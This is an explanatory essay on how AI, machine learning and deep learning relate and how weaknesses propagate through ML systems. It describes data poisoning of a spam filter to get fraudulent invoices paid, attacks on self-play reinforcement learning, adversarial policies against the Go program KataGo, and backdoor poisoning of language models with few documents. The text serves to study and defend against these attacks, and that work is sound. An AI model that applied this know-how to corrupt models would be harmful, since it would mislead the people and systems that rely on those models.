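# AI, machine learning and deep learning as nested fields, and how weaknesses spread through systems built on them

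## What artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning each include

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that normally take human intelligence, such as diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs adjust their own settings to fit examples, so programmers don't have to write those settings by hand. Deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. These distinctions matter for understanding how a weakness spreads through an AI product. A mistake learned from examples is scattered across the program's settings, so it is harder to find and correct than a mistake in a hand-written rule, which someone can read in the code.

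### Defining AI and machine learning

Most definitions of AI start from what the machine is supposed to achieve. In their standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treat AI as the study of agents. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a good one acts to serve its goals as well as its information allows. This definition allows any internal design.

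Governments needed a definition they could apply to products. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, began work on one in 2018, and its member countries chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI". Under the 2023 wording, which the OECD explains in *What is AI?*, an AI system is a machine-based system that has an explicit or implicit objective and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its physical or virtual surroundings. These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The European Union used nearly the same wording in Article 3(1) of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI products.

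The European Commission, in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), breaks the EU definition into seven elements. Most of them also apply to much ordinary software, which runs on a machine, has a purpose and produces outputs that affect things. Adaptiveness after deployment is optional. Inference is the element that distinguishes AI systems from other software, and the Commission recognises two families of technique that make it possible: machine learning, and reasoning from knowledge that human experts have encoded. The legal definition therefore rests mostly on aim and partly on method. It does not settle where AI stops. The OECD concedes that there is no red line, only a continuum, and gives the example of optical character recognition (turning pictures of text into text). The public used to regard it as AI and mostly no longer does, although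 it runs on textbook AI methods.

Textbooks still use the definition of machine learning that Tom Mitchell gave in *Machine Learning* (1997). By this definition, a program learns if more experience E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. For an email filter, T is sorting messages into spam and legitimate mail, P might be the share of messages it sorts correctly, and E is a collection of messages that people have already labelled. *Dive into Deep Learning*, by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, contrasts this with the software of an online shop, which follows the same business logic however many orders it processes, until its developers change the code.

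Many things count as experience under Mitchell's definition, and the Commission lists several kinds. In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers attached. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers attached, and the program looks for structure in them, for instance by grouping similar chemical compounds. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives a reward when they succeed, as a robot arm might while it practises grasping.

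### A spam filter, worked through

Suppose the filter looks at two facts about each message: the number of links in it, x₁, and whether the sender is in the user's address book, x₂, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It adds these up into a score, with a weight on each:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

It then squeezes the score into a probability that the message is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Statisticians call this formula logistic regression. The three numbers w₁, w₂ and b are its *parameters*. Training sets their values, and the formula with those values is a *model*, a function that takes in a message and gives back a probability.

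Training the filter requires a measure of how wrong it is on a given example, called the *loss*. The usual choice here is −ln(p) when the message is spam and −ln(1 − p) when it is not, so a confident wrong answer gives a large loss. *Training* is the search for parameters that make the average loss small. If all three parameters start at zero, every message gets p = 0.5. A spam message with three links from an unknown sender then has a loss of −ln(0.5), about 0.69. From calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is (p − y) times that weight's input, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The slope for b is just p − y. For this message, the slopes are −1.5 for w₁, 0 for w₂ and −0.5 for b. Moving each parameter against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size gives w₁ = 0.15, w₂ = 0 and b = 0.05. The same message now gets p ≈ 0.62, and its loss falls to about 0.47.

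A training run repeats this step over thousands of messages, often going through the whole collection many times. In the single step above, the weight on known senders did not change because the message held no evidence about them. If someone had mislabelled the message as legitimate, the same arithmetic would have moved w₁ just as far in the opposite direction.

Suppose training ends with w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = −3 and b = −1. A new message with four links arrives from a stranger. Its score is 2.2 and the probability of spam is about 0.90. If the sender were in the address book, the score would be −0.8 and the probability about 0.31. Computing these answers from new inputs, with the trained parameters fixed, is called *inference*. Lawyers use the word more broadly. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" in the AI Act as also covering the building of the system, which an engineer would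 call training.

Mitchell's P here is how often the filter sorts new messages correctly, which is what the user cares about. Training lowers the loss on old messages, and a model can have a low loss on those but still sort new ones badly.

### What makes learning deep

A person had to choose links and address books as *features*, the inputs that the filter weighs, and the filter can use only the features it is given. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) shows how limiting this is. Doctors have used logistic regression to help decide whether to recommend a caesarean delivery, but a doctor first has to give the system the relevant facts, such as whether the patient has a uterine scar. The same formula would be useless on a raw MRI scan, because no single pixel correlates appreciably with complications during the birth.

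Deep learning deals with this by composing many functions, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. With three steps, the model computes

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

Each step is a *network layer* with its own parameters. In the textbook's illustration of an image classifier, an early layer detects edges by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels. The next layer responds to corners and contours, which are collections of edges, and the one after that to parts of objects. The output layer then names the object. Training adjusts the parameters in all the layers together to reduce the loss at the output, and the network learns to detect edges because this helps reduce the loss, without a programmer telling it to do so. Researchers call the intermediate descriptions *representations*, and they use "deep learning" to mean that a network learns its own representations over several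 layers.

There is no agreed number of layers that makes a network deep. Such a number would be hard to set because, as Goodfellow and his co-authors explain, depth depends on what counts as one step. Logistic regression has a depth of three if multiplication, addition and the sigmoid function are counted separately, but a depth of one if the whole formula is counted as a single step. They therefore describe deep learning as involving more composition of learned functions or concepts than traditional machine learning does.

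### The nested circles

The same textbook shows the fields as a Venn diagram of four nested sets, with AI on the outside, then machine learning, representation learning, and deep learning in the middle. Representation learning covers any method that learns its features from the data, including shallow methods that do so in a single stage. Most explanations of the three terms resemble this diagram, but popular versions leave out representation learning. Caltech's explainer for the general public describes the three-set version.

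An expert system is artificial intelligence but not machine learning or deep learning. Its builders interview specialists, write down their knowledge as facts and rules, and add a program that chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. The Commission's example is early medical diagnosis systems, which used a patient's symptoms to infer a likely illness. The approach works poorly when the rules have to cover everyday life. In their textbook, Goodfellow and his co-authors describe how Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common knowledge, processed a story about a man named Fred shaving in the morning. Cyc's facts included that people have no electrical parts. Because Fred was holding an electric razor, the program detected a contradiction and asked whether he was still a person while shaving. The textbook's case for machine learning rests largely on such failures.

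A decision tree learned from data is an example of machine learning but not deep learning. The tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email has more than two links or whether its sender is in the address book. To build the tree, an algorithm tries many possible questions, keeps the one that best separates spam from legitimate mail, and repeats the process on each of the two resulting groups. The result is a set of readable rules, so the OECD classes decision-tree learning as symbolic AI that uses machine learning. If a person wrote the same tree by hand, it would be a small expert system. Whether a system counts as machine learning therefore depends on how it was made, which may not be clear from the finished rules.

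Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, belong to deep learning, the innermost field. Each is a deep network, typically with billions of parameters, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't require people to label examples, because the text itself contains the right answer. The loss at each position is −ln of the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually followed, which is the spam filter's loss with a much longer list of options.

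### Cases that fit badly

Linear regression fits a straight line to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method in 1805, in a book about the orbits of comets. Arthur Samuel of IBM used the term "machine learning" in the title of a paper on checkers in 1959, so Caltech's date for the term, the 1970s, is too late. Although linear regression is older than the term, it meets Mitchell's definition because it has a task, a measure of error and data that improve the fit. iTeh's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Overview of computational approaches for AI systems*, a standards seller's summary of a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists it as a machine learning method, along with decision trees and neural networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors use logistic regression, a close relative, as the example in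 the machine learning ring of their diagram.

European regulators are less sure. In its guidelines, the Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation from the legal definition, and mentions linear and logistic regression in the same sentence. It also suggests that long-established use is a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation, objected to an earlier text of the guidelines. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, it argued that the exclusion applies to regression only when it is used for optimisation, and that the law still covers a logistic regression that helps decide who receives public benefits. That seems the better reading, because the Commission itself distinguishes adjustments that make a computation faster from adjustments to how a system decides.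 But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Another paragraph of the guidelines implies that some machine learning falls outside AI. The Commission writes that a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's may technically count as machine learning but is too simple to be an AI system. The Commission also excludes a chess program that searches ahead with a hand-written formula for judging positions, although it elsewhere lists search among the AI techniques. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was broadly a program of that type, and both the OECD and Goodfellow's textbook treat it as AI.

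Strictly, only part of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, belongs in the inner circle, although people commonly call the whole program a deep learning system. That part is a deep network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses those numbers to decide which continuations to explore and then picks a move. Programmers wrote the search by hand, and it is an older kind of technique that belongs in the outer circle. Training also uses the search results to adjust the network's parameters, so that the network gives higher probabilities to the moves the search favoured. Engineers supply the rules of the game, which, as the OECD points out, are enough to determine legal moves but not good ones.

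A chatbot that calls a calculator has one component that belongs to none of the three fields. When asked to multiply two long numbers, the language model writes text in an agreed format that names the calculator and the numbers. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, runs the calculation and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its reply. The calculator learns nothing and only carries out operations that people have fully specified, which is the kind of software the AI Act's drafters meant to exclude, but the chatbot as a whole is an AI system under any definition.

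### Whether the nesting holds

One can object to drawing the three fields as nested circles because AI is defined by its aim, machine learning by its method and deep learning by its structure. A category defined by aim need not contain one defined by method. For example, an agronomist who fits crop yields to rainfall uses a method classed as machine learning without trying to imitate intelligence. Similarly, an engineer can choose the weights of a small layered network by hand, which gives it the structure of deep learning without any training.

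In his essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that most of what the public now calls AI is what researchers had for decades called machine learning. He objected that the new label implies an ambition to imitate human thought, which much of that work never had. The history of the field supports his argument. By 1980 expert systems dominated AI and statistical methods had fallen out of favour there, so much of the research that now counts as machine learning took place in other fields, such as pattern recognition. Machine learning flourished in the 1990s by borrowing from statistics and tackling practical problems. The research communities therefore overlapped, and none fitted entirely inside another.

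The techniques are still nested. Deep learning is part of machine learning by definition, because a deep network whose weights were set by hand has not learned anything and so is not an instance of deep learning. Machine learning is part of AI more by convention, because textbooks and standards bodies list its methods among the techniques for building AI systems, whatever else people use them for. The agronomist's regression can therefore be an AI technique even though this use of it is not AI. The convention is less settled for the simplest methods, some of which the Commission has excluded.

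The circles are unsuitable for classifying whole products. AlphaZero and the chatbot both combine trained networks with code that people wrote, so a label such as "deep learning system" describes only one component, usually the most conspicuous one.

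## Being a kind of method and being a part of a system

Deep learning is a kind of machine learning, whereas a trained model is part of a larger product. People use both relations to argue from a weakness in one place to a weakness in another, but the arguments need different support. Every deep learning method is by definition a machine learning method, so a weakness that affects all machine learning methods affects all deep learning methods. If a spam filter learned from wrongly labelled messages, the email service around it may go wrong too, but that depends on what the service does with the filter's output.

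We can infer that a method has a weakness from the class it belongs to only if every member of that class has the weakness. We also can't infer that a whole class has a weakness because some of its members do. A flaw that researchers find in some deep networks may be absent from decision trees and from other deep networks.

### A rule system exposed to poisoned data

Suppose a company pays small invoices automatically, using a rule that a programmer wrote by hand: if an email is legitimate and contains an invoice for less than €500, pay it. The payment program cannot itself determine whether an email is legitimate, so it takes the answer from the spam filter in the previous section and records it as a fact. The program has no trained parameters, and with a few dozen more such rules it would be an expert system.

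The filter had w₁ = 0.8 for each link, w₂ = −3 for a known sender and b = −1. It blocks any message with a score above zero, meaning a spam probability above 0.5. Suppose a fraudster got many link-filled messages from strangers labelled as legitimate before training, so that training gives w₁ = 0.2 instead and leaves the other two parameters unchanged. A stranger's invoice with four links would have scored 2.2 with the old weight. It now scores −0.2, a spam probability of about 0.45, so the filter lets it through. The payment program then applies its rule correctly and pays the fraudster.

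This is data poisoning (altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants), and the program it harms here never learned anything. If the company replaced the filter with a hand-kept list of blocked addresses, that program would no longer be exposed to poisoning, even though its payment rule would be the same. A deep network that sits unused on a researcher's disk belongs to the innermost of the nested fields, but poisoning it harms nobody. People therefore can't tell what a program depends on just by knowing what kind of program it is.

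### The parts of the stack

Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, define an ML-based system as an information system that executes machine learning components and uses their output. By this definition the filter and the payment program together form an ML-based system, because one uses the other's output. The paper lists the parts of such a system as *assets*, the information-security term for anything that has value to an organisation and needs protection. Six of them lead from raw data to product:

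- the data source, meaning the population, process or environment that supplies raw data (here, the company's incoming mail);
- the dataset, which developers make by cleaning and preparing the raw data, and which they use to train and test the model;
- the learning mechanism, which consists of the training and test programs, the development software and the settings that govern training;
- the trained model itself;
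- the ML component, the piece of software that implements the model;
- the whole system, including the payment program.

The trained model depends on both the dataset and the learning mechanism, and every later part of the system depends on the model. The model is distinct from the software component that runs it. That component can have a memory bug even when the model is well trained, and running a poisoned model in bug-free code does not correct its answers.

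Developers may also start from a pre-trained model that another organisation supplies. Once the system is in use, it also depends on its input data, the computers it runs on and the organisation that operates them. Programs around the ML component may control who can submit input, prepare that input, process the output and monitor for problems. Different people can supply each of these things, and Kawamoto and his co-authors count hundreds of combinations of who supplies what, each with its own possible attackers.

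The word "stack" comes from computer networking, where each level of software relies on the one beneath it. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, applies the idea to machine learning. Its five levels are training, testing, storage, adaptation and execution. These are activities, whereas Kawamoto's assets are mostly things, but in both schemes the upper parts depend on the lower ones. *Odyssey* adds that people and programs can use an upper level without knowing anything about the levels beneath it. An accountant who reads the payment log may not know that a trained filter is involved, let alone who labelled its examples.

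The stack for large language models has more parts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, divide it into eight stages. These include the documents and memories that an application fetches for its model, and the tools the model can operate. They point out that "poisoning" is too vague by itself, since an attacker might alter the pretraining data, the fetched documents, the tool descriptions or the stored memories.

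### From a weakness to a failure

Kawamoto and his colleagues take their security terms from the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. A *threat* is a potential cause of harm to assets and organisations. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in an asset. It causes no damage by itself, but a threat can exploit it to cause damage. A *control* is a measure against risk. In the invoice example, the vulnerability is that the company trains its filter on labels nobody has checked, the threat is a fraudster who alters them, and a control would be a second person who reviews a sample.

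Their taxonomy deliberately covers only attacks. But a tired employee can also mislabel messages by accident, and training then gives the same w₁ as if a fraudster had mislabeled them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out terms from the engineering of reliable computers that cover both accidents and malice. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. A fault is dormant until some input or condition activates it.

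These terms apply to each part of a stack in turn. In the poisoned filter, the wrong weight is a fault that lies dormant while the filter handles messages without links. The fraudster's four-link message activates the fault and produces an error, the score of −0.2. The filter fails when this error reaches its output as the label "legitimate". To the payment program, this failure is an external fault, which produces an error (a false entry among the recorded facts) and then a failure (the payment). Avižienis and his co-authors describe this general mechanism as *propagation*, in which the failure of one component is a fault for the component that receives its service.

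The chain also extends backwards, since the wrong weight came from the wrong labels. Those labels affected the filter when it was made, rather than through bad service it received while running. The 2004 paper counts the creation or modification of a system among the ways faults propagate, alongside interaction between finished components. In machine learning, weaknesses propagate by creation during training and by interaction during inference. An engineer can stop the interaction by disconnecting the filter, but that doesn't repair w₁.

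The starting point of the chain is partly a matter of judgement. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", and an investigator could reasonably blame the weight, the labels or the lack of any check on them. The paper connects the two vocabularies by defining a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault harm the system. An attack is then an external fault that someone causes on purpose.

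These terms are harder to apply to trained models because "correct service" assumes some account of what the system should do. The payment program's rule provides one, but nobody has written down which messages are spam, which is why the company trained a filter. Everyone expects the filter to get some messages wrong, so a single misclassified email is weak evidence that anything is broken. A more useful test, from Avižienis and his co-authors, is whether failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A poisoned model that is wrong only about the fraudster's invoices can pass this test on frequency but fail it on severity.

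### When a fault matters

Many errors never become failures. The system may have redundancy, intended or not. It may also overwrite the corrupted part of its state before using it, or never use that part at all. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, a paper from the early 1990s, Voas and Miller state three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a fault in a program to cause a failure: an input must cause the program to execute the fault, the execution must leave the program's data in a wrong state, and that wrong state must affect the output. When an error disappears before it affects the output, they say that the program has *cancelled* it.

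The poisoned weight shows all the possibilities. The filter multiplies w₁ by the number of links in every message, so it executes the fault every time. If a message has no links, the product is zero whatever the weight, and the score is right. If a stranger's message has one link, the score is −0.8 instead of −0.2, but the filter labels the message "legitimate" either way, so the error is cancelled. The error is also cancelled at ten links, where the score falls from 7 to 1 and the label is still "spam". At four links, the fault changes the label from "spam" to "legitimate".

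The conditions turn into a calculation if someone can estimate how often each one holds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the company's mail passes through the filter and the rest bypasses it. Of the messages that pass through, half contain at least one link and so get a wrong score. Of those with a wrong score, a tenth get a wrong label. The probability that a given message ends up with a wrong label because of the fault is then

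0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045

Out of 1,000 messages, 900 reach the filter, 450 get a wrong score and 45 get a wrong label. The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, so each applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. Measured over all the mail, they would be 0.45 and 0.045, and multiplying 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.045 would give about 0.018, less than half the true rate. Each further part of the stack adds another factor. If one in fifty of the wrongly labelled messages contains an invoice for less than €500, the fault causes about 0.9 wrong payments per 1,000 messages.

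In *PIE* (short for propagation, infection and execution), Voas (1992) proposed a way to estimate such factors by experiment. Testers first run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches a chosen line. They then alter that line and count how often the resulting data differ. Finally, they put a random value into one of the variables, let the program continue and see whether the output changes. In an example from Voas and Miller, an altered line produces different data in 345 of its 1,000 executions, so the estimate for the second step is 0.345.

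All of these estimates depend on how the inputs are chosen. Voas and Miller stress that testability is a property of a program together with a way of selecting its inputs. The figure of 0.045 applies to the company's ordinary mail. A fraudster who knows about the weakness will send a four-link message through the filter, and all three conditions are certain to hold for that message. Although a low failure rate in ordinary use is good evidence that accidental failures will be rare, it is poor evidence that the system will withstand attacks.

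Voas and Miller also found that faults tend to escape testing when a program turns many possible inputs into few possible outputs. A spam filter is an extreme case, because it reduces every possible email to one of two labels. They advise making such a module reveal more of its internal state, which here would mean reporting the probability as well as the label. Testers would then notice that one-link messages had moved from 0.45 to 0.31. But this can also leave downstream programs less protected, because any program that used the probability directly would receive the error too.

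Whether an error survives also depends on how the next part combines its inputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero's search averages the network's estimates over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel. Conventional chess programs search on the assumption that each player picks the best available move, which carries the largest errors up to the final decision. Suppose four continuations are all truly worth 0 and a network rates them +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5. The average is 0.1, but a search that takes the highest rating returns 0.5. Averaging works less well if the errors all lean the same way. The paper suggests that averaging out errors may help explain AlphaZero's success, but does not test this separately.

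### Can every deep learning system be poisoned?

A common argument is that all deep learning can be poisoned because all machine learning learns from data. This also assumes that deep learning is machine learning and that whatever learns from data can be poisoned. The first assumption is true by definition, and the conclusion follows from the three premises together. The problem is in the two premises about data, which must use the word in the same sense.

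In Mitchell's definition, a program learns from experience, so the first premise is true if "data" just means experience. Winder and his co-authors use the word more narrowly when they observe that some machine learning methods don't rely on data, such as reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards. The third premise requires a still narrower sense. To poison a model through its data, an attacker must be able to alter that data, so it must come from a source the attacker can reach.

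AlphaZero is the hard case. Silver and his colleagues started its network from random parameters and gave it no human games, only the rules. For chess it learned from 44 million games that it played against itself. Training compared the network's move probabilities, p, with those from the search, π, and its predicted result, v, with the actual result, z, which the rules code scored as −1, 0 or 1. The loss was

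l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large parameters θ. AlphaZero calculated both training targets, z and π, itself, and no outsider contributed to its training data. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo first learned from databases of recorded games. Someone could have planted false records in those databases. Both programs use deep learning, but only AlphaGo depended on records of other people's games.

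An insider with access to AlphaZero's training could still corrupt it by changing the rules code so that a certain losing position counted as a win. The recorded outcome z would then be wrong for every game that ended there, and the network would learn to aim for that position. It is unclear whether this counts as *data* poisoning. Kawamoto and his colleagues would probably treat the code as part of the learning mechanism and call the attack model poisoning. But they also allow a "process" or "environment" to be a data source, and a game simulator could be either. Their taxonomy doesn't settle the question because it covers only supervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later work.

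Researchers have shown that attacks on reinforcement learning work when the attacker has some such access. In *Execute Order 66* (2022), the attacker alters the observations an agent receives in training, aiming to make it behave normally except in a chosen situation. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns attacks through another agent's behaviour, which AlphaZero rules out by playing both sides. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) comes closest to AlphaZero's case because the attack targets self-play. The attacker removes some of the learner's moves during training, and the learner did not recover even with three times as much further training. However, the attacker kept removing moves throughout that extra training, so the result shows that the learner couldn't adapt to the interference, not that the damage would last after the interference stopped.

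Self-play doesn't guarantee isolation either. The chess program Leela Chess Zero also learns from self-play, but volunteers generate the games on their own computers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the volunteers' software uploads the games to a central server, which uses them to produce new network weights. A volunteer could in principle upload fake games, and whether that did any harm would depend on the server's checks and the share of fake games. Language models that train on their own output have even more places where bad data can enter. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists several, including starting datasets, human feedback, evaluation logs and collections of retrieved documents, and warns that repeated rounds of training can amplify a small contamination.

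Replacing the argument's third premise would repair it. An attacker can poison a model if the attacker can alter material used in its training, the alterations survive any checks, and they affect training in the way the attacker wants. All three conditions concern a particular system and its suppliers, and none follows from the system's use of deep learning.

Excluding outside data also leaves other weaknesses in place. KataGo is a Go program that learns through self-play in AlphaZero's style. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of it. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent had no access to KataGo's training and made only legal moves. One version still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions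 per move, so averaging over a search does not cancel every error. The paper also reports that other researchers used a similar attack against a replica of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

### Is a product with a vulnerable model vulnerable?

The second argument is that a product contains a vulnerable model, so the product is vulnerable. This is invalid as it stands, because a whole need not share the properties of its parts. For example, a company might run a new spam filter alongside its old one for a month, logging the new filter's answers without acting on them. Even if the new filter were badly poisoned, it would not cause any email to be misfiled.

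The argument needs four more premises to be valid. An input that activates the weakness must be able to reach the model, and another part of the system must use the model's output. The error must then persist to the product's final output, and that output must be a failure of the product. These are again Voas and Miller's conditions, applied to a stack instead of a single program.

Each added premise can be false in practice. Kawamoto and colleagues note that no known algorithm produces models that behave correctly on every adversarial example (an input altered to make a trained model get it wrong). They recommend controls elsewhere in the system, such as a program that restricts who can submit input. This recommendation would make little sense if a vulnerable model automatically made its product vulnerable. How a system uses its model matters as much as who can reach it. Two systems could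 use identical models, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

Dependence also comes in degrees. Avižienis and his colleagues describe a range from total dependence, where any failure of one system makes the other fail, to complete independence. They define trust as accepted dependence and add that people may accept it without thinking. One measure of a system's trust in another is how little it does to tolerate the other's failures. The payment program does nothing, so its trust in the filter is complete, whether or not anyone at the company decided this.

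The argument still has some value as a warning. Knowing that a product contains a vulnerable model is a good reason to check where the model's inputs come from and where its outputs go. Both can change even if the model stays the same. If the company starts acting on the new filter's outputs when the trial month ends, the premise about use becomes true.

### Where each weakness belongs

A full description of a weakness gives both the kind of method it affects and the part of the system where it begins, but most descriptions give only one. Weaknesses often affect a wider range of methods than the publicity suggests. Winder and his colleagues cite attacks that poisoned spam filters and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), misled linear classifiers with altered inputs, and copied decision trees by querying them. These weaknesses therefore occur across machine learning, though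 not necessarily in every learning system. On present evidence, attacks that exhaust a system's computing power are specific to neural networks, and prompt injection (text that a language model follows as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one) is narrower still. Ordinary bugs and excessive permissions are older than AI. The middle column of the table gives the widest field in which each weakness occurs, and the last column gives the part of the stack where it enters.

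| Weakness | Widest field | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Machine learning | Data source or dataset |
| Tampered model or training process | Machine learning | Pre-trained model, learning mechanism or trained model |
| Adversarial examples | Machine learning | Input data during use |
| Queries that copy the model or expose its training data | Machine learning | Input data during use |
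| Inputs that exhaust computing power | Deep learning | Input data during use |
| Prompt injection | Language models, within deep learning | User input, retrieved documents, stored memory or tool output |
| Software bugs and hardware faults | All computing | Learning mechanism, ML component, other software or computing environment |
| Excessive permissions | All computing | Whole system |

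## How altered training data reaches predictions

Data poisoning, which the fraudster in the invoice example used against a spam filter, can serve three aims. One is to make a model worse at everything, which might suit a competitor. Another is to cause errors only on chosen inputs, such as one sender's invoices. The model must then work well otherwise, or its owners will replace it. The third is to plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input contains a particular trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks ranging from flipped labels that lower overall performance to backdoors that preserve accuracy on clean inputs. The triggers it lists include faint patterns in images, single words, whole sentences and styles of writing.

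Owners who measure a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs will notice if an attacker has damaged its general performance, but a well-made backdoor leaves that accuracy roughly unchanged.

### The attacker's problem

An attacker who poisons data never sets the model's parameters directly. The attacker chooses some examples, and the learner then fits a model to those and everything else. Write D for the clean data, Q for the poisoned examples, θ for the parameters and L for the training loss. The learner computes

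θ*(Q) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D and Q together)

and the attacker looks for

the Q that maximises G(θ*(Q))

where G measures how far the attacker succeeds. Mathematicians call this a two-level optimisation, because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker usually has a limited choice of Q, for instance at most 250 documents, each of which must get past the developer's filters.

The three aims differ only in G. For general damage, G is the average loss on ordinary test inputs. For errors on chosen inputs, G is the share of those inputs that get the attacker's preferred answer. For a backdoor, G is the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour, minus a penalty for any change on inputs without the trigger.

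The upper level is hard to solve because the attacker has to train a model on each candidate Q to find out how good it is, and outsiders rarely know D or the training settings. In most of the experiments in this section, the researchers therefore wrote their poison to a fixed recipe and trained on it, without searching for the best Q. Their results show what a fairly simple attack can do, but are weak evidence of what the best possible attack could do.

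### A boundary that moves

Suppose a factory classifies its pumps by how strongly they vibrate. It has 100 readings labelled healthy, with a mean of 2, and 100 labelled failing, with a mean of 8. The classifier puts its boundary midway between the two means, at 5, and treats any pump above it as failing. An attacker replaces five of the healthy readings, which also averaged 2, with readings of 42 that keep the healthy label. The sum of the readings labelled healthy rises from 200 to 400, so their mean rises from 2 to 4 and the boundary moves to 6. The classifier now treats pumps with readings between 5 and 6 as healthy instead of failing.

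A control program stops any pump that the classifier labels as failing. Before the attack, it would have stopped a pump with a vibration reading of 5.5 and called a technician. Now that pump keeps running until it breaks or its vibration passes 6. The attack doesn't change the labels of pumps at 3 or 9.

The size of the shift depends on the share of the data the attacker controls. Replacing k of A's n readings with the value v moves A's mean by k(v − 2)/n and the boundary by half of that. If the factory had 1,000 healthy readings, the same five false ones would move the boundary only to 5.1. The attacker can also use a larger number of less conspicuous readings. Twenty readings of 12 have the same effect as five of 42 and look more like readings from a real pump.

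A classifier that used medians instead of means would resist this attack. The median is the middle value when the readings are sorted. Suppose A's readings are evenly spread from 0 to 4, about 0.04 apart. Replacing five of them with very high values moves the median by at most five places, so it rises from 2 to at most 2.2, and the boundary to at most 5.1. False readings of 42 and 42,000 have the same effect, because only their order counts. With means, five readings of 42,000 would put the boundary above 1,000. An attacker has to control about half of the readings to move a median without limit. A deep network has no obvious counterpart to the median, which is one reason researchers have looked for other defences with mathematical guarantees.

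Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give the learner's side of the problem in a more general form. If a share ε of the training examples is poison, the learner minimises

L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε)L_clean(θ) + εL_poison(θ)

For small ε, the parameters move by about −εg/H, where H is the curvature of the clean loss at its minimum (a matrix if there are many parameters) and g is the slope of the poison loss at the same point. The formula is exact for the factory's mean. The mean minimises half the average squared distance to the readings, so H = 1. The slope of the poison loss at 2 is 2 − 42 = −40, so with ε = 0.05 the mean moves by 0.05 × 40 = 2.

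Near a minimum the loss is almost flat, so a small shift in the parameters barely raises it. Halder and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth, the damage on clean data generally grows with the square of ε, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. In their experiments with language models, they measured damage as the relative rise in *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token (a word or word fragment). A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The damage instead followed a power law, Cε^a, with an exponent a that was not a whole number and drifted with the model's size and the length of training. They can derive such exponents in a simple regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, but it is still a hypothesis that the same thing happens in language models.

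In both cases, the general damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, so an attacker who wants to cause it has to supply more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant a backdoor. Earlier experiments on language models gave the attacker a set share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs that much.

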